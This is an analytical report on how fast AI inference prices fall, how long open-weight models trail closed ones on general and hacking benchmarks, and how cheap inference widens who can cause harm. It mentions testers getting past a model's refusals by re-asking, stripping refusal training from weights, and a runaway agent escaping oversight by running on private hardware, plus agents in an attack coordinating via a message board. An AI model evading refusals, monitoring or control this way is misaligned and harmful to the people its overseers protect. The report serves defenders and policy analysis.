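Estimates of how fast the price of a given capability falls range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. Epoch AI's widest-ranging study tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached certain scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year, and the other rates ranged from 9 to 900. These rates are annualized, so a price that fell thirtyfold in six months would have a rate of 900 a year (30 × 30), even if it then stopped falling. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

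A later Epoch AI report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, with Luke Emberson, 2026), measures the cost per question, which takes account of how many tokens a model uses. It finds that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare this to the price of a $50,000 car falling to $296 in two years. They say the price of AI has fallen at this pace for five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the data start in 2023 and that the earlier part of the trend is an extrapolation.

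The report's most striking example is GPQA Diamond, an exam of difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent, and that GPT-5.6 Luna scored roughly the same in mid-2026 for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. Roodman and Bye date o3 to 31 January 2025, but OpenAI released only the smaller o3-mini that day and o3 itself in April, so either the model or the date seems to be wrong, though the price drop is enormous either way. Luna is a closed model, so the example shows what OpenAI charges but not what hardware someone else would need.

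Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated a slower fall of 5 to 10 times a year from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark by its price at the time, then fitted the equation

log(price) = a + b × performance + c × time

where performance is the log-odds of a correct answer. The number c is the yearly change in the log of the price at a fixed level of performance. On GPQA Diamond it was about −1.67, which means that the price fell by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The factor was 11.7 on competition mathematics and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified. The programming estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with no fall at all.

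*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of 21,024 posted prices, gives the lowest estimate of how fast the cost falls. Zhu estimates each model's capability from many benchmarks and measures how the average price per token has changed at a given capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40 per cent a year, with an interval from 10 to 59 per cent. The prices of individual models fell by only 7 per cent a year. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that were more capable than older ones at a similar price, so a customer who never switched models would have missed most of it. Half the decline happened in February and September 2025, and Zhu finds no clear fall from January to July 2026.

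| Estimate | Price measured | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest price per token at a fixed score | To March 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Roodman | Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a given score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | Average list price per token at a given capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |

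Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Gundlach and colleagues found smaller falls than Epoch AI's first study, and one reason they give is that a study of prices per token ignores the extra tokens that reasoning models use. They also left out the very early period, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Their result is fairly close to Roodman's, and their interval for mathematics, from 5 to 26 times a year, includes 13.

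The rate also depends on how new the capability is. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Roodman and Emberson found that the cost of matching a record score falls by about 66 per cent a quarter at first (about 75-fold a year) but by only 32 per cent a quarter after two years (about 5-fold a year). Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of the highest band of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, and the price of the lowest only 1.7-fold. One explanation is that a company with the only model at a certain level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. A study that concentrates on record scores will therefore report a much faster fall than one that also includes older, weaker models.

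Zhu's figure is low partly because it is an average, while the others track the lowest prices. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a given capability threshold, and that price fell by only 37 or 57 per cent a year, depending on the threshold. The thresholds were fairly low and the prices were per token, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

If developers tune cheap models to do well on GPQA, the price of a GPQA score will also fall faster than the price of useful scientific help. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose scores showed signs of such contamination, the estimated fall in price slowed to between 29 and 32 per cent a year. The ranking of models hardly changed, but the gaps between them did, and the price index depends on those gaps.

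None of these studies establishes how fast the price of ordinary work is falling. Zhu's first version, published in August 2026, included a result for the price per completed task, but the November revision withdraws it. Three estimates, using different periods and methods, showed the price per task rising 36 per cent a year, rising 120 per cent a year and falling 38 per cent a year, and none of the three can be distinguished from no change. The main problem is that Zhu had only one measurement of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The series also covers only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman and Emberson's list of the cheapest, so it can't refute their estimate.

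There is good evidence that someone willing to switch models can buy a recent exam-level result for 5 to 13 times less each year. The price of messier work is probably falling substantially too, but nobody has measured it well enough to give a number.

### How much comes from better algorithms

A price can fall because chips improve, because sellers accept less profit, or because a model needs less computation to do the same thing. Only the last is algorithmic progress, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate it. They looked at open-weight models, which any cloud company can offer, assuming that competition keeps profits low. The price of a given GPQA score from the best-value open models fell 4.6-fold a year. They divided this by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware, which left an algorithmic improvement of about 3.2-fold a year.

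The hardware adjustment is somewhat uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues say hardware costs fall by 30 per cent a year, but the title of the page they cite gives a 30 per cent annual rise in performance per dollar. That rise would be a factor of 1.3, leaving a factor of 3.5 for algorithms. Epoch AI's newer figure of 49 per cent would leave 3.1. The factor for algorithms is about 3 in each case, but the true figure is lower if chips have improved faster at inference than at general computation. If inference performance per dollar had doubled every year, only 2.3 would be left.

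The choice of models affects the estimate more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model instead of only the best-value ones, the price fell 1.2-fold a year. After adjusting for hardware, they estimated that models had become slightly less efficient, though the interval around that estimate also includes a moderate improvement. They suggest that developers of the other models may have been aiming for speed or for skills the benchmark doesn't measure. This is plausible, but it means that the threefold figure describes the best-value models, which buyers have to find.

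The paper also compares its result to an experiment that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency, excluding hardware improvements. That gain was spread over the whole period from 2023 to 2025, or about 1.8-fold a year, so it supports a slower rate than the comparison suggests.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines four estimates of efficiency progress and gives half the weight to the one based on inference prices, because it considers inference the ideal measure. That estimate is 3.2 times a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.8. The paper describes it as much lower than other measures, but also as close to the rate at which training has become more efficient. Epoch AI similarly estimates that better methods and data cut training costs about threefold a year. A rate near three seems the most defensible, but it includes gains from distillation and longer training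 as well as from better design. Distillation and longer training use more computation up front so that each answer needs less.

### Why the best results keep getting more expensive

The cost of getting the best available score has gone up. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the leading model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as the price per token generally fell. Costs rose because newer models were often bigger and generated far more reasoning before answering. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the cost rises tenfold. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on an early version of the ARC-AGI puzzles.

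Some of the steady rise in benchmark scores came from paying for more computation per question, at least on the GPQA exam. Among the best-value models, GPQA performance improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant, so a user on a fixed budget would have seen less of the improvement. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and programming.

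Redwood Research argues that rising costs per task are misleading because the tasks have got longer. It estimates that frontier models cost about 3 per cent as much as a person on tasks at their 50 per cent time horizon, and that this share has not increased as the models have improved. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 in an engineer's time would cost about $30 in inference. The model could still be cheaper even if the employer needed several attempts and had to pay someone to check them.

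That is a response to people who expect inference costs to stop AI from doing longer jobs. But it can't explain the rising cost of GPQA, because the exam's questions have stayed the same length. The models were using more computation to answer the same questions better.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that training with rewards makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well, and every user has to pay for those longer outputs. Epoch AI replied that harder tasks often need more steps anyway, and that these costs matter mainly in the short run because the price of a fixed capability falls so fast. Both points are compatible with AI companies' growing spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year. Cheaper tokens have encouraged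 customers to use more of them, and the company also has to train its next model.

### One task over three years

The long programming job described earlier would have cost $375 with Mythos Preview. At Zhu's rate of decline, 40 per cent a year, a job of the same quality would cost $225 after one year, $135 after two and $81 after three. At Roodman's rate, 13-fold a year, it would cost $29 after one year, $2.20 after two and 17 cents after three.

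The slow figure assumes that the job always takes the same number of tokens, and the fast one assumes that a long programming job gets cheaper as quickly as an exam question. Neither is a forecast. The actual cost will most likely be somewhere between them, because a buyer can look for the cheapest model but it is harder to tune a model for real work than for a benchmark. The range is still wide enough to change a firm's decision, since at $81 it would consider which jobs were worth the money, while at 17 cents it could run the job on every program it owned each night.

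A lower price doesn't necessarily make a model easier to run on a home computer. If the price falls because sellers batch more requests or accept less profit, a model that needed 500 gigabytes of memory still needs that much. A smaller machine can do the same work only if someone stores the model's weights less precisely or trains a smaller model to match it.

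## How long before a frontier capability can be run by anyone

Anyone who wants a closed model's abilities without going through its developer has to wait for an equally good open-weight model, however cheap the closed model becomes. The capability lag is the time between a closed model first reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it.

### How to measure a lag

Researchers usually take an open-weight model's score on a test and find the first closed model that scored at least as high. The lag is the time between the two release dates. To measure the lag for home computers, they count only open-weight models small enough to fit on one.

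For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 151.6 on its capabilities index. GPT-5 had scored slightly lower, at 150, the previous August. The first closed model in Epoch's table to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.5. The lag is therefore 153 days, or about five months.

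A small error in a model's score can change the estimated lag a lot. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would only have matched GPT-5, and the lag would have been more than eight months. The uncertainty interval around its score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the lag for any single model is a rough estimate.

The release date can also be ambiguous. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service from 23 October 2026 but published the weights only on 4 November, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?*, a Vietnamese news article. The engineer Sebastian Raschka, who tracks these lags, uses the later date. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his work, says the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had been released 64 days before the weights. Counting to 23 October instead would shorten the lag to 52 days. No open-weight model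 had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so the best open weights were still at a level that closed models had reached 93 days earlier.

An open-weight model can match a closed model within months of its release and still be well behind the best closed one. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Both scored about 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, but by then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

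### Lags on general tests

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since 2023, or about 7 points on its index. In May 2026 it estimated that the average gap since January was four months, or 8 points. The second average covers less than half a year and only a few leading models, so the extra month is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind.

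Eight points is also roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The same gap can amount to a four-month lag because the frontier moved unevenly. In Epoch's table, the top score stayed at 150 until mid-November 2025, then rose to nearly 158 by early March. When closed models improve that quickly, an open-weight model can be a few months behind and still be much weaker.

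Raschka's results cover May 2024 to December 2026, and most of his lags are between two and six months. Artificial Analysis often revises its main index, so he uses one fixed version to compare models from different years. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Llama's lag in 2024 was close to the 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which doesn't suggest that the gap is steadily closing.

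He compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use, so Mythos Preview would not have counted while Anthropic restricted it. His figures therefore understate how far open-weight models trail what the companies have built.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. That is almost twice the lag that yaroslavvb found for the same model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, puts open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

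### What one gaming card can run

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that anyone with a single top gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost less than $2,500, and the models had up to 40 billion parameters. Epoch had earlier estimated that open-weight models of any size lagged the frontier by 5 to 22 months.

The range is partly due to the different tests. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, from July 2025, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, six months behind the first closed model in Epoch's data to do as well. It scored 71 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the science exam, nearly eight months behind the first closed model to do as well. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

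Epoch doesn't seem to have updated this finding, which dates from August 2025 and is old for this field. Its list of open-weight research contained no newer version in late November 2026. Its May 2026 data allow a rough check. Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, has 35 billion parameters. At 4.5 bits each, they take up about 20 gigabytes, so the model fits on the same card. Epoch gave it a score of 144.9, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed about ten months earlier.

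That is within the old range, but the estimate is based on only one model and has a wide uncertainty interval. Epoch also tested the version Alibaba hosts, and someone at home would probably have to use a quantized, slightly worse one. For home use, a lag of about a year is probably a safer assumption than six months.

### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tests

General indexes are of little use for judging when a dangerous skill becomes available. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found that they performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

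The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in programs, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 suited someone with one to three years' experience, 19 suited someone with three to ten years', and eight suited an expert. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. AISI found DeepSeek V4-Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out three months before Opus 4.5, so that would put V4-Pro's lag at between five and eight months.

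The second part, with the same token limit, tested the models on attacks against simulated networks, including the 32-step company attack that Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking skill even when new.

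AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the knowledge to break into the next machine or because it loses track of a long plan. That distinction may not matter to defenders for long, since an attacker could write a scaffold that keeps track of the plan. The newest closed models were far ahead. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole attack.

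The open-weight models were cheaper, and DeepSeek's was very much cheaper:

| Model | Run of 100 million tokens | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

AISI compared the cost per task of Opus 4.6 with that of GLM-5.2, and the cost of Opus 4.5 with that of DeepSeek V4-Pro, counting only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. These were presumably among the easier tasks, so the figures don't show what a difficult break-in would cost. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, whose prices may differ. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help only if DeepSeek sometimes got past the steps where it usually stalls.

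Refusals hardly slowed the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, and AISI got round this by asking again a few times.

### Kimi K3 and the distillation theory

AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3 was the first good test of whether they would. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July, as Chang reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026).

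UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together before its weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* places it well behind the leading American models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, compared with 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never reached the highest level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

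It did better on the simulated company network, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the American leaders. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished in six and seven of theirs.

These results give two different lags. An open-weight model that could finish the attack at all arrived less than four months after Mythos Preview first did so in April. But Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that AISI reported for Opus 4.6, which came out nearly six months before Kimi K3's weights. The shorter lag matters more for an attacker who can make many attempts and doesn't mind being noticed, while the longer lag matters more for one who needs to succeed the first time.

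The security company Irregular got similar results in a separate test. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable on long attacks than GLM-5.2, which often completed the early stages but solved none of the challenges in one set. Kimi K3 made progress on the hardest set but had no verified successes.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak exploit scores. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have had many examples of programming but very few of exploits.

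The theory fits the difference between Kimi K3's general and hacking scores. Raschka's 95-day lag for the model starts on 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which suggests that the two models scored about the same on his general index. GPT-5.5 did clearly better on ExploitBench, scoring 40.7 per cent in CAISI's slightly earlier tests.

But there are simpler explanations. Moonshot may not have put much effort into teaching its model to write exploits. The leading American models had also improved very quickly, since even Mythos Preview had scored only 57.2 per cent in those earlier tests. Fable had been public for about five weeks when Kimi K3 came out, so Moonshot had little time to copy it, though it could have used older Claude models. GLM-5.2 is also a partial counterexample to the distillation theory, because CAISI found it closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.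 The theory is plausible, but the test scores can't confirm it.

If it is right, filters on closed models also delay dangerous skills in open-weight ones, because a developer can't copy answers it never receives. The delay would last only until an open-weight developer taught its model those skills directly. In August Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That title somewhat overstated the model's ability. By October Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, but that closed models had reached the same level six to seven months earlier.

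### Is the real lag longer or shorter?

Tuning for benchmarks probably makes many published lags too short. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. CAISI tested this on PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another language, and found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. On GPQA Diamond, which is public, GLM-5.2 scored half a point higher than Opus 4.8. Both scored about 91 per cent, so the test may be too easy to separate them.

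*How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks more generally and finds that public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Epoch's estimate of four months rests largely on public tests, so adjusting it by that factor would give nearly eight months. But private tests can also make open-weight models look worse than they are. Test owners often run these models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host lowers a model's scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 itself and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

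Open-weight models also seem weaker at long and messy work, as they were on AISI's networks. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were capable of many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's fortune. In November it published a test of professional tasks. CafeF reports that GLM-5.3 completed 2.7 per cent of them and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 5.4 per cent, while the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, completed only 12 per cent, though that is more than four times GLM-5.3's score.

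However, testers seldom make much effort to get the best out of an open-weight model. AISI made no special effort and thinks it slightly underestimated what these models can do. The choice of instructions seems to matter, since GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower in CAISI's maths tests without the ones Z.ai recommends. A criminal group that cared about one kind of attack could spend weeks improving the model's instructions and scaffold, or could train the model further, which it can't do as freely with a closed model.

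Token limits in tests could also hide some of a model's ability. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon on hacking tasks rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when researchers gave it ten million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed. GPT-5.3 Codex is closed, but open-weight models may gain in the same way, and their tokens are cheaper. A comparison at equal cost would give DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times as many tokens as Opus 4.5. Higher limits don't necessarily shorten the lag, though, because closed models benefit from them too. When AISI raised the limit on its short tasks to 50 million tokens, each open-weight model matched the same closed models as before.

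The published lags seem more likely to be too short than too long, at least for general ability. AISI reports a slight underestimate that would shorten them, but the private tests suggest lengthening them by much more. For hacking, AISI and Epoch used different tests and both estimated lags between four and seven months, so defenders should probably plan for that range.

### Renting, running a server and running at home

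Once the weights are public, there are three levels of access.

**Renting the model.** A hosting company runs the model and charges per token, so the user needs only an account and a way to pay. Users can rent practically all the leading open-weight models this way, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it ran out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other organisations host the model. A host can filter requests and close accounts much as a closed developer can, but a customer it turns away can try another host.

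**Running the model on a server** gives the user control of the software, and nobody else has to see the requests. The same models are available, but the hardware is expensive. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the largest open-weight model in the world. It has 2.8 trillion parameters in a file of about 1.56 terabytes, and CafeF says it needs a server with around eight of Nvidia's specialised cards. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips.

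A user can rent the server instead of buying it. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and installed them on cloud machines, and a company or a criminal group could do the same. At a hypothetical price of $5 per chip per hour, eight chips would cost $960 a day. A small business could afford that, though it is too much to spend out of idle curiosity. The cloud company would normally know that a customer had rented chips, but not what the model was doing on them.

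None of the leading models fits on a gaming graphics card at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro's file already uses only about 4.5 bits per parameter, so it can't be compressed much further, and it would fill 49 cards with 32 gigabytes each. Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, a medium-sized model with 280 billion parameters, would need about 158 gigabytes at the same precision, which an enthusiast with an expensive workstation might manage. One card can hold models such as the 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 or Google's Gemma 4 31B.

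Within about four to eight months, a new frontier capability tends to reach anyone who can rent a model or a server. It tends to reach people with one good gaming graphics card after roughly a year. Keeping models off home computers does little to stop a determined attacker who can rent a server several months earlier.

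## What cheaper inference changes about who can cause harm

Defenders can use the time before a new capability spreads beyond its developer's control to prepare for its misuse. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of who gets a capability during that time, and in what order.

### Who meets a dangerous capability first

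The model starts with the money that a developer spends on computation for training. How many operations the money buys depends on the price of chips, and how much performance the operations buy depends on the algorithms:

performance = A(H(investment))

H converts dollars into operations, and A converts operations into performance. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, so the richest developers can build more capable models than before (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then a student could afford to train one, and anyone with $1,000 to spend could presumably train a much better one.

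Suppose a model can break into company networks once it passes a certain level of performance. The developer with the largest budget reaches that level first. A medium-sized company reaches it when costs have fallen, and eventually an individual can afford it too, but by then the largest developer has a stronger model. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities, and that they may be able to use their better models to defend against everyone else's.

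Some specialised models are exceptions because they need little computation. By the paper's figures, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much as GPT-3. The leader's advantage also shrinks when better performance stops mattering. Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, may be close to that point, because a better model can hardly make a message more convincing once it reads as if a colleague wrote it.

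The model describes training, and falling training costs alone would spread capabilities fairly slowly. If they fall threefold a year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost $10 million in about four years and $10,000 in more than ten. Publishing the weights removes most of that wait, because nobody else has to pay for the training. The cost that matters then is inference, and lowering it has similar effects. More people can run a given model, and a rich user can run it for longer or on harder problems.

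Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to people who would misuse it. For hacking, the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured is a rough guide to its length. Defenders can't use all of that time. Suppose the lag is six months, the developer takes one month to find out what its model can do, and programmers need two more to write fixes. Hospitals and water companies then have three months to install them. They would have longer if the developer warned them before releasing the model, and less time if it noticed the capability only after release.

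### More people, more attempts and more copies

When inference gets cheaper, more people can afford to use it. Most of them mean no harm, but a larger group is more likely to include someone who does. If one person in a million would attempt a certain attack, a thousand people who can afford it will probably include no attackers, but a hundred million would include about a hundred.

Low prices can also change how people commit fraud. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that fraudsters used to choose between sending a crude letter to thousands of people and writing a careful one to a single victim. With a model, they can send everyone a careful letter. At the price the paper gives for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, $0.75 per million input tokens, reading 4,000 tokens about each of 100,000 people would cost $300, plus the cost of writing the letters.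 Companies have also spent years teaching employees to look for bad spelling and generic greetings, which are easy to avoid with a model. But Zhang and colleagues add that someone still often has to choose the victims and run the campaign.

A lower price also lets one attacker try more often. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

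1 − (1 − p)^n

A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $850 and a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt could afford ten attempts at the higher price, and would have a 9.6 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At the lower price, the same budget would cover 714 attempts and raise that chance to 99.9 per cent.

This comparison assumes that the cheap model is as good as the expensive one, which it usually isn't. But it costs 71 times less, so it still gives more successes for the same money if its chance of success per attempt is more than about 1/71 of the expensive model's.

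Cheaper inference also lets the same hardware run more copies at once, so the attempts that $850 buys can finish sooner, though their number stays the same. If one attempt lasts ten hours, 714 in a row would take nearly ten months, while 714 at once would take ten hours. A company that reads its security logs once a week would probably not notice the attack until it was over. Copies can also help each other, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did through their message board.

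Finally, a model can become cheap enough to run on hardware the user controls, where no AI company can monitor it. Anthropic could report the GTG-1002 espionage campaign because the spies were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, Anthropic could not have seen what they were doing. Zhang and colleagues note that running models this way makes attackers harder to identify and therefore harder to deter.

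People can also undo the refusal training in downloaded weights, often easily. They might not need to with Kimi K3, because UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack networks.

### When 714 attempts are hardly better than ten

The formula for repeated attempts overestimates what cheap attempts can achieve, mainly because real attempts are not independent. A model that fails because it lacks a method for getting past a particular defence will probably fail again for the same reason.

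Suppose a model has no chance against nine networks out of ten, and a 10 per cent chance per attempt against the tenth. Its average chance per attempt is still 1 per cent. But against one network chosen in advance, ten attempts would succeed 6.5 per cent of the time, and another 704 would raise that only to 10 per cent. An attacker who instead tried 714 different networks once each should break into about seven. Cheap attempts therefore help a criminal who will accept any victim more than they help a spy who wants one ministry's files.

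Detection also limits the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of alerting a defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of ever getting in can't rise above 1/(1 + 5), or about 17 per cent, even if inference is free.

The success rates from tests are uncertain too. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and the best closed model in seven. If these are the true rates, an attacker would need 22 attempts with Kimi K3 to have a 90 per cent chance of success, and two with the closed model. But a model with a true rate below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent might also succeed once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI also note that the simulation's designers deliberately built a route through it. A real network may not have one that the model can find.

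Irregular thinks the strongest closed models are ahead more in reliability over long operations than in basic security knowledge. If so, repeated attempts may make up for part of the gap. But at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one of Irregular's test suites, and even 714 attempts don't help with a task that a model can't do.

### Hacking, biology and runaway agents

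Cheap inference helps hacking more directly than other kinds of harm, because so much of the work can be done by computer. A model can search for flaws, write the exploit and test it, all in software. The attacker still has to find a victim and turn the break-in into money or secrets, but needs no laboratory and may be able to work entirely from home.

Biological weapons require physical work. In an invented example, if each attempt at a biological procedure cost $5,000 in materials and equipment plus $85 for a model's advice, someone with $50,000 could afford nine attempts. If the advice were free, they could afford ten. In the laboratory trial with novices, access to models didn't measurably improve performance on the main task. Someone who already has laboratory skills might benefit more, but neither this example nor the trial shows how much.

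Because this physical work is still necessary, governments can control it. Pilz and colleagues suggest restricting laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker even if the relevant knowledge is widely available. But a pandemic could do far more damage than most cyberattacks, and Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find treatments for toxic agents that a weaker model helped design. A small increase in the probability of a biological attack could therefore matter more than a large increase in ordinary hacking.

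Cheaper inference could also make it harder to detect loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside the control of the people responsible for it. An agent that escaped would need somewhere to run. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue that the most capable agents currently have to do their reasoning through a small number of cloud providers. They consider traffic to those providers the most reliable structural sign by which outsiders might detect a runaway agent. As agents move onto private computers, outsiders have less to observe.

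As hardware requirements fall, a copy of a model could hide on more computers, though one of the strongest models would still need a specialised server. A smaller model needs only one good gaming card, which far more people own. The smaller agent is less capable, however, and it would also have to avoid detection by the computer's owner, who might notice games running very slowly.

When Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026, nobody had confirmed a real case of the loss of control they describe. The attack on Hugging Face in July came closer, but OpenAI ran the agents behind it and could contain them once it understood what was happening. It could not contain an open-weight model running on thousands of other people's machines.

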